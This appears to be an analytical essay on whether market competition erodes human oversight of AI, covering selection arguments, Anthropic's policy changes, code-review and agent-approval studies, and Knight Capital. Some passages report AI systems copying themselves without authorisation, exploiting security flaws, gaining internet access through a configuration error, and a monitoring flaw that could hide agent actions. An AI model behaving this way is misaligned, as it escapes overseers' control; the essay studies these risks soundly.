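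Hendrycks cites a trend from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its programmers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned by playing against itself, and nobody can inspect its strategy in the same way. He concludes that people have had less oversight at each step. They certainly understand the newer systems less well, but a company can switch off AlphaZero as easily as Deep Blue. If a decline in understanding, review or authority counts as a loss of oversight, a defender of the argument can nearly always find one somewhere. Marxists could likewise choose which capitalist interest a policy served.

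To be falsifiable, the claim would have to specify which form of oversight competition will remove, under what conditions and by when. For example, one might predict that the share of AI decisions that a person reviews will halve within ten years where firms compete on price and review costs them more than it saves, and that it will fall more slowly where firms have no competitors.

### Whether the effect feeds back

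Competition among firms provides a plausible feedback mechanism, similar to the one in Alchian's example of rising wages. A firm without human review can cut its prices and attract customers, so more of the industry's work goes unreviewed. But if all firms drop review in the same year and cut their prices equally, customers get the savings and review disappears without any selection among firms.

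Hendrycks and colleagues describe another feedback mechanism. As people rely on AI, they lose the skills needed to take over again, and the systems become harder to switch off. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such systems to a power grid, which nobody can shut down without enormous disruption. The lack of oversight would then help sustain itself, even if competition ended. But this isn't a functional explanation in Elster's sense, because nobody benefits from the lost skills. It is closer to Van Parijs's example of the man whose obesity keeps him from exercising.

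Kulveit and colleagues add a political mechanism. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. It is at least clear who would have to act here, because a company can hire lobbyists and "capital" cannot. One could check whether the companies that save most by dropping oversight also spend most on opposing laws that require it.

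### Breeding and natural selection

Firms differ in how much they oversee AI, but a firm can change its practice quickly. If it drops review in January and brings it back in June, its growth that year is weak evidence about the effect of either practice. States keep their institutions for longer, but there are few states, and they seldom disappear. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival, which would be anticipatory choice.

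Hendrycks also treats AI systems as units of selection. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems will meet these conditions and that selection will favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread at people's expense, whether or not they have intentions. For example, a company is more likely to keep a system that is inconvenient to switch off.

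This is a broad notion of selfishness. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies it even to AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand.

Hendrycks says the Price equation formally justifies Lewontin's conditions. But the equation would also hold if every change in AI systems came from engineers redesigning them, so it cannot show that selection will matter more than design.

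Boudry and Friederich (2025) argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that a process that meets them can resemble natural selection in biology more or less closely. In typical biological cases, small changes arise without foresight and pass from parents to offspring. AI developers, by contrast, make large, planned changes and borrow improvements from one another's systems, which tangles lines of descent and reduces the influence of natural selection.

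They compare AI development to the domestication of animals. People choose which AI systems to copy and can choose obedient ones, so even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish AI. But the philosophers accept that AI systems would be dangerous if they went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

The comparison with breeding is a good objection to the argument that competition will produce selfish machines, but it gives much less reason to think that organisations will keep human oversight. Breeders also compete, and if customers prefer a faster system that is harder to stop, a developer who insists on selling a slower one may lose business, however well she understands the danger.

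The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed the question in the journal *PNAS* in April 2026. Boudry explains in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection happens without human control.

They also contrast AI with farm animals in a diagram in their article on the website of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Breeders selected animals for traits that did not affect human control over their reproduction. A cow that gives more milk, for instance, is no better at opening gates. Developers, however, will probably select AI for cognitive ability, which may make it harder to control.

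Boudry replied in *PNAS* that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close this danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex AI systems only by how they behave, and tests may miss rare disasters. Suppose, for example, that a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks. A developer who tests it on 100,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then use it for 100 million tasks, about a hundred of those will end in disaster.

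They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Since society might collapse, they want regulators to act before the risk is obvious. The possibility of collapse is a reason for precaution, but it is not evidence that selection will remove oversight.

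Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to tell when breeding is giving way to something wilder. They would check whether a system can:

- create copies of itself without human help;
- pass on its instructions, memories, tools or code;
- vary what it passes on;
- face pressures that favour some versions over others;
- reach computers, cloud services or other parts of the outside world.

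They ask whether a system can "become a lineage". A bank's loan software might lack most of these properties, yet the bank could still stop reviewing the software's decisions. The software would then have no lineage of its own, and any selection would be among banks.

Hendrycks expects AI to evolve quickly because a system could change itself hundreds or thousands of times an hour. But selection for what customers want also depends on how quickly customers respond. If they decide once a year whether to renew a contract, they do not judge separately each of the thousand changes a system might make in between.

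### When oversight pays for itself

The argument needs oversight to cost an organisation more than it saves. Let c be the cost of reviewing one decision, p the chance that the decision is wrong, r the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and L what an uncaught error costs the firm. Review pays for itself if

p × r × L > c

Suppose an insurer pays £2 for each review. The table, again with invented figures, shows how its interest in review could change.

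| Situation | p | r | L | Expected saving per decision | Worth £2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI makes an error in 1% of decisions | 1% | 60% | £500 | £3.00 | Yes |
| A better AI halves the error rate | 0.5% | 60% | £500 | £1.50 | No |
| The insurer must also compensate customers for errors | 0.5% | 60% | £1,500 | £4.50 | Yes |

The second row supports Hendrycks, since more accurate AI makes checking each decision less worthwhile. The third row supports the opposite argument, that accidents, lawsuits and unhappy customers will hurt firms without oversight. Whether competition favours review can therefore depend on who pays for errors.

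Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, compared a market that punishes errors with one that does not. They gave arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers to groups of twenty AI agents. All the agents used the same language model, but each had its own system prompt, or standing instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for every answer. If an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters replaced it with a new one. An AI wrote the new agent's prompt by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

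In one market, each wrong answer cost an agent 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to avoid losing money. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it produced. The experimenters also ran a version without money, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random, to separate the effect of selection from any changes the rewriting itself tended to produce. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

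| Version | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents could not have planned this, because they had no information about the payment rules or their own performance. Accuracy collapsed when tokens cost money because working through a calculation takes tokens, and agents that skipped the work survived longer. Pilgrim and colleagues call accuracy and token use correlated traits because selection on one also changes the other. Accuracy also rose in the version without selection, so rewriting alone may have raised it, though with only ten runs the rise could be chance. Selection may therefore account for only part of the improvement under fines. The case for selection is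 stronger in the token market, where accuracy fell even though rewriting may tend to raise it.

The prompts that spread in the token market instructed agents to give no reasoning or explanation. In a real firm, this would also remove explanations that a human reviewer might want to read. Selection for lower costs could therefore make oversight harder even if oversight itself were not selected against. But the experiment had no reviewers, and the researchers chose the rule that the most profitable agents would be copied. The experiment shows what selection could do in a market like this, but not that real markets work the same way.

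Real customers can often tell when they have received a wrong answer, but not always. Airline passengers will hear about a crash, but someone whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim may never learn of the mistake, in which case it will not prompt her to switch insurers. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, which are also risky. The comparison holds best for AI failures that are as visible as a plane crash and as easy to trace to a company.

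Hendrycks accepts that firms have some economic incentives to make AI safer but thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. He expects that systems that break the law when it pays will outperform systems that never do. Whether it pays depends on the penalty. If breaking a rule earns £1 million and regulators catch one violation in ten, a fine has to exceed £10 million to make the violation unprofitable on average. Even then, some violators will escape detection for years and grow. The prospect of a rare disaster may also do little to restrain a firm that can go bankrupt before paying for it.

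Selection against errors also does not necessarily favour *human* oversight. If a second AI system catches as many mistakes as a human reviewer and costs less, firms that use it instead will do better, even under strict liability. People would stay involved only if customers, insurers or laws required it, or if they caught errors that the machines missed.

Keeping the authority to correct or stop an AI system may cost much less than reviewing everything it does. A company that pays £2 to review each of a million decisions a year spends £2 million. Employing a few engineers who can correct or stop the system might cost £200,000 a year, however many decisions it makes. Cutting review would then save ten times as much as giving up authority, so the pressure to cut it is greater. Authority becomes expensive when using it causes delays, as when a director has to approve every purchase, or when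 the company has to keep staff who could run the business without AI. The disappearance of routine checks therefore does not show that companies will soon be unable to switch their systems off.

### Other reasons why review might shrink

Even if firms with less review grow faster, the lack of review may not be the reason. More accurate AI could attract customers by making fewer mistakes, and also lead firms to see less need for review. To isolate the effect of review, one could compare firms that use the same AI for the same work but review different shares of its decisions.

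Firms might also drop review because it saves money, with or without competitors. Comparing them with monopolies and public agencies would help test this. If a tax office with no rivals stops checking its software's decisions as soon as private accountants do, competition is probably not the main cause. The comparison is imperfect because tax offices must also meet budgets and satisfy politicians.

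Oversight may also fail without anyone removing it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee it closely. A clerk who has to approve 4,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about seven seconds for each. The firm still pays for her review, so it gains no advantage over its rivals, but she can hardly review anything in that time.

Finally, managers may drop human oversight because they believe that competition destroys firms that keep it, whether or not this is true. If enough managers do so, the prediction comes true even if no firm has lost business because of oversight. To rule this out, one would need to know whether firms with oversight were already losing customers when their managers decided to drop it.

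### Forecasts without explanations

People usually give functional explanations for things that already exist, whereas Hendrycks and the others predict a future in which human oversight is rare. They can still appeal to a dispositional fact about the present, that firms would do better without oversight, but they also need a reason to expect this fact to make oversight rare.

Hendrycks defends making predictions without knowing how future AI will work. He notes that people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity, and had a theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA. But astronomers predicted eclipses from long records of a regular cycle, and there is no comparable record of economies run by AI. In the case of evolution, Darwin already knew how useful traits spread. The evolution example therefore supports predictions from a mechanism that we know in outline, and Hendrycks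 still has to show that selection among firms or AI systems is the mechanism at work.

A forecast can be well supported without an explanation. Suppose surveys in many industries showed that the share of AI decisions under human review had fallen by about five percentage points a year for ten years. It would be reasonable to expect another fall next year, whatever the cause. But a government could not learn from the surveys how to stop the decline.

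| If review is disappearing because | It might stop if |
|---|---|
| Firms with review lose customers to cheaper rivals | A law requires review from every firm in the market |
| Managers wrongly fear that their rivals are dropping it | Firms can verify that their rivals still review decisions |
| Review costs more than it saves, even without competitors | Review becomes cheaper, or firms pay more for their errors |
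| Systems that resist being switched off outlast the others | People control copying and can revoke every copy |

For the last of these cases, Rana and Singh recommend measures such as forbidding AI systems to acquire cloud computing on their own and requiring developers to test that they can shut their systems down. These rules could prevent uncontrolled evolution but would not stop a bank from dropping review to cut costs. Hendrycks proposes shaping the motives of AI systems, constraining what they can do and building institutions that encourage cooperation. The institutions are the most relevant to a bank under pressure from its rivals, because review costs the bank just as much when its AI system behaves well.

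A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. If a government requires human review because it believes Hendrycks, and review survives, he may still have been right about what would have happened without the law. But he would have to say beforehand which laws would be enough to preserve review. Otherwise he could credit even a weak law whenever an industry kept its oversight.

### If someone restored it

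Pettit's idea of resilience suggests a different claim, that the *absence* of oversight would be resilient. Firms might drop review for any reason, such as a fashion among managers, and competition might then remove it again whenever a firm restored it. Competition need not have caused the original change, as long as a firm that restored review would lose business to rivals without it and then either drop review again or shrink.

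Oversight could also be resilient. Suppose firms drop review after a few quiet years, an AI system then causes a serious accident, and customers or regulators make the firms bring review back. This is like Pettit's example of harsh penalties, which politicians restore after a shocking crime. Review would return this way only if people could trace the accident to its absence and some people still knew how to do the work. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about lost skills, an accident after twenty years may come too late for firms to restore review.

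A temporary law would help to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a government makes every firm review its AI decisions for three years and then lets the law expire. If firms have lost the skills to review decisions, they will struggle to comply even while the law is in force. If competition prevents oversight, they will comply, then stop reviewing when the law expires, soonest in industries with the most price competition. If firms keep reviewing decisions even in those industries, the absence of oversight was not resilient, whatever first caused it.

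## Evidence on why human oversight of AI shrinks or grows

Most of the evidence so far comes from companies that develop AI and from software teams that use it to write code. It is much better evidence of what happens inside organisations than of which ones survive.

### Fear of what rivals might do

Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, has had a policy on catastrophic risks since 2023. In the policy's change log in 2024, it restated its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to make its systems safer while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful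 companies could no longer do safety research.

Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but that it looks likely enough to prepare for. By its own account, then, the company chose the change in anticipation of competitive losses, not because careful developers had already suffered them. Its decision is evidence that fear of competition can weaken a safety commitment, whether or not the fear is justified.

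The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying its work in some situations, depending on what its competitors are doing.

| What Anthropic has strong evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
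| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

If a careless competitor is close behind, none of these commitments requires a delay. Hendrycks expects oversight to give way in that same situation.

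Although Anthropic gave up a promise to pause, it clarified in April that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy also adds some oversight by requiring Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its systems every three to six months and outsiders to review some of these reports. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, which would increase monitoring without necessarily involving more people.

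We should be careful about taking a company's stated reasons at face value, since blaming competition sounds better than saying that a pause would have cost it money. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company also gave another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a system had reached a danger threshold could trigger expensive precautions or even a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to make that declaration, and a company with no rivals could have the same incentive.

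*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the post objected that the old policy had been presented as unconditional, and called the move to a conditional one massive. Both points seem to me to describe the old text accurately, but only the first bears on how competition might reduce oversight, because it suggests that Anthropic had worried about competitors from early on.

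One could eventually test whether Anthropic's actions match its stated reason. If the company gets strong evidence that all its competitors have good safeguards, it should be willing to delay until its own are as good. If it instead finds another reason to carry on, competition was probably not the main cause of the change. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes an appendix on competitors, so this test remains possible.

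Many experts share the company's worry. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. "Competitive dynamics", in which a race leads developers to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Saeri and colleagues stress that the ratings summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies.

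### More code than people can review

Workload can reduce review even if nobody decides that review is unnecessary. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting, or "merging", them. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

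| Measure | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person other than the author reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that got a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share that the company merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The number of developers also grew, so the company's total output rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

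Although the percentages fell, the amount of human review increased. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People reviewed roughly 211 of these, up from 89, and commented on 65, up from 39. But the number that received no human review also rose, from 11 to 99. Whether oversight shrank therefore depends on whether one counts the work reviewers did or the code nobody reviewed. The unreviewed code matters more for the risk of an undetected fault.

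Some details suggest that reviewers were overloaded, rather than that they trusted AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as the others. Reviewers did not get faster either. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took more than about 63 hours from first draft to merging before the surge, and more than about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through this kind of review. Late in the period, it also chose to let AI approve some changes automatically, which was not just a result of the backlog.

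Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones (reverts) did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it does not show that the missing human reviews had been useless. AI tools had taken over much of the checking, so the comparison is between two kinds of review, not between review and no review. Developers may also fix a fault without reverting the change that caused it, or may not discover it for years. The merge rate is even less informative, because a more lenient reviewer will approve more bad code.

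Code review also teaches engineers how their colleagues' code works. If fewer engineers learn this, reverts may stay rare until something breaks that nobody knows how to fix. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of lost skill, which He and colleagues did not measure.

The study cannot show selection among firms because it covers only one, which remained in business throughout the decline in review. The chief technology officer may have set the target because he feared falling behind competitors, but He and colleagues did not study his reasons. They also call the company unusually favourable to AI because it did not limit developers' spending on AI tools.

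*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more organisations in less detail, reporting review rates in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate stayed roughly constant. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a minority of prolific contributors may account for it.

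The lowest rate, below 30 per cent, was for "fleet operators", who run many AI agents. The rate for fleet operators was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so the agents cannot explain the whole 50-point gap between this group and the 80 per cent rate. Perhaps many fleet operators were senior people whose colleagues had never checked their work closely. At most, some 20 to 25 points of the gap have appeared since early 2024, unless the rate fell well below 30 per cent.

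Review can also be scarce where price competition is weak. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members. The pattern was the reverse for work without AI. Many open-source projects give their software away and have no paying customers to lose to a cheaper rival. A shortage of volunteers' time is a more likely explanation than price competition, though employees of competing companies also contribute to some projects.

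### How people come to approve without looking

Coding agents can run commands, delete files and send data elsewhere, so many of them ask the user's permission first. Anthropic studied how people use its agent, Claude Code, which by default asks them to approve each action. According to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki, about 20 per cent of new users' sessions ran with automatic approval, compared with more than 40 per cent of sessions by people who had used the agent at least 750 times.

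Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9 per cent of the time against 5 per cent for newer users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as letting the agent work alone but stepping in when something seems unusual. If so, they reviewed fewer of its individual actions. They may also have given it harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched it no more carefully.

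The study's findings, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggest that trust grew gradually. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of work without a human message grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily, with no jump when a better model came out, so better models are unlikely to be the whole reason. But the researchers note that some users may simply have changed a default setting to suit a preference they already had.

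Another possibility is that no user changed their habits, and those who approved everything automatically were more likely to keep using the agent. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically, and 15 of them reach their 750th session. Of the other 80, who find the constant requests tiresome, only 20 get that far. Automatic approval would then rise from 20 per cent among new users to 43 per cent (15 out of 35) among experienced ones. Ruling out this selection effect would require following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

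A survey of 202 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), asked how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The sample is too small to determine whether reviewing code carefully makes any difference to how developers review actions. But careful code review does not guarantee careful review of actions, which matters because an agent can do damage with a command that never appears in the finished code.

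In the same survey, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. The survey does not show which came first. A developer might grant more autonomy because she is tired of approving actions, or approve them carelessly because she has already decided to trust the agent.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites research finding that Android users often paid little attention to permission requests or did not understand them. It also notes that no earlier study had examined how developers decide on an agent's individual requests. A company could therefore require human approval for every action, and report that people approve 100 per cent of actions, while hardly anyone reads the requests.

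None of these findings about approval depends on competition between firms. A hobbyist working alone can also get tired of clicking "yes". A work deadline might add to the fatigue, and one could check this by comparing how the same people handle requests at work and on their own projects.

### Pauses after agents reached outside systems

Oversight has also grown, at least for a while, after incidents. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed training on 1 October. Anthropic also paused some of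 its work in 2026 after its agents reached outside systems.

These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the argument about competition, that no developer can stop while it has rivals. OpenAI had rivals and still stopped. But its September pause lasted less than a month, and competition might still prevent a company from pausing for a year.

It is harder to say whether competitors gained. Customers use models that a company has already released, so they would not notice a break in training until the next model came out late. Measuring any loss would then require comparing how many customers left with how many had been leaving before, and allowing for rivals' new releases in the meantime. If two competitors pause for about the same time, neither gains much on the other, though both may lose ground to a third. The Straits Times reports no loss of customers to rivals, but three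 weeks after training resumed, it would have been too early to see one.

The pauses look like an example of Pettit's resilience, since people restored control after something disturbed it. But OpenAI mostly responded by restricting what its agents could reach and testing those restrictions, partly with other agents. This need not have increased the number of actions that people review. The changes also do not show whether OpenAI's controls are now adequate. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it actually used, but they had not verified this.

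A law can increase oversight even at companies that have not had an accident. An audit law like Illinois's puts the same duty on every developer it covers, so a developer that complies does not fall behind the others, though it may fall behind developers the law does not cover. But an audit checks a company's practices, not each decision its AI makes, so a company could pass while its staff reviewed fewer decisions every year.

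### A firm that weak controls ruined

Competition can select for or against oversight only if oversight affects which firms grow or survive. The best-known case of automated software ruining a firm, which predates today's AI, suggests that oversight helps firms survive. The firm, Knight Capital, was a large American stockbroker that used software to send customers' orders to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described what went wrong in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

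In the summer of 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of Knight Capital's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, the eighth server started running code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In about 45 minutes, the system made more than four million trades while handling 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million. Other investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

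The Commission noted that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review such an installation. A review would have been cheap. If it cost $200 and had an even chance of catching the mistake, it would have paid for itself as long as the chance of a $460 million loss exceeded about one in 1.15 million per installation ($200 divided by half of $460 million). Knight evidently did not assess the risk this way, which is much easier to do in hindsight.

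The people at Knight had the authority to stop the system but did not understand what it was doing quickly enough to use that authority well. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading had started, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse.

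The case gives only weak support to the idea that selection preserves oversight. We would also need to know how many brokers had equally poor controls but came to no harm, and how many careful ones lost business because their controls were expensive. Brokers also had other reasons to be careful. A 2010 rule already required them to have controls on this kind of trading, and the Commission fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. If other brokers improved their controls after 2012, they may have done so because they learned from Knight's disaster or wanted to avoid a fine, rather than through selection.

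### How to separate the mechanisms

The most important missing evidence is a record of how much oversight many firms keep and whether those firms later grow, shrink or close. Without it, nobody can say how much of the change in oversight is due to selection. The 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* could be a starting point if someone added data on their revenues and closures, though a company may review its public code differently from the code it sells.

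A better study would follow several hundred firms that use AI for the same kind of work, such as settling insurance claims. Every month for five years, the researchers would record what share of the AI's decisions a person reviewed, how long each review took and who could stop the system. They would also record the firms' prices, customers, errors and closures. The Price equation could then separate how much of the overall change in review came from some firms growing relative to others and how much came from decisions within firms.

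The dates of those decisions would help explain them. If a firm cuts review after losing customers to cheaper rivals, it is probably responding to those losses. If its sales are steady but its managers are warning one another about competitors, it is more likely acting out of fear. A queue of unreviewed claims that had grown for months beforehand would suggest that workload was the cause. The researchers could also compare firms that have cut review with similar firms that have not yet done so, as He et al. did with developers who had started using AI and colleagues who had not yet started.

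Dates alone would not be enough to separate these two causes, because a manager may have overloaded staff and fear rivals in the same month. The researchers could therefore assign firms at random to three groups. They could tell firms in the first group how much review their competitors actually do, give firms in the second extra trained reviewers free of charge, and give firms in the third neither.

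| If review is shrinking mainly because | Firms that learn the true figures | Firms with free reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Managers overestimate how much rivals have cut | Restore some review | Change little, if they still think review slows them down |
| Reviewers cannot keep up | Change little | Review more decisions, and more thoroughly |
| Firms with less review win customers through lower costs | Change little | Lose fewer customers than the third group |

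Free reviewers both relieve overwork and save money, and either effect might help. To tell the effects apart, the researchers could give some firms the cash value of the reviewers instead. If trained reviewers are hard to find, the money will immediately help a firm whose main problem is its costs, but it will do little at first for one whose main problem is its workload.

The study would have to be large, because few firms close in any year. If firms with little review had a 4 per cent chance of closing each year, and firms with a lot of review had a 6 per cent chance, about 18 per cent of the first group and 27 per cent of the second would close over five years. With 200 firms in each group, researchers would have about an even chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard. With 400 in each, the chance would be about four in five. There are enough insurers and software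 companies for such a study, but far too few companies developing the most advanced AI. For those, researchers will have to rely on dated documents and on events such as OpenAI's pause.

Even five years may be too short if review mainly prevents rare disasters. According to the Commission's order, Knight changed part of its old trading code in 2005 without retesting it. A study that ran from 2006 to 2011 would have recorded no loss from this mistake.
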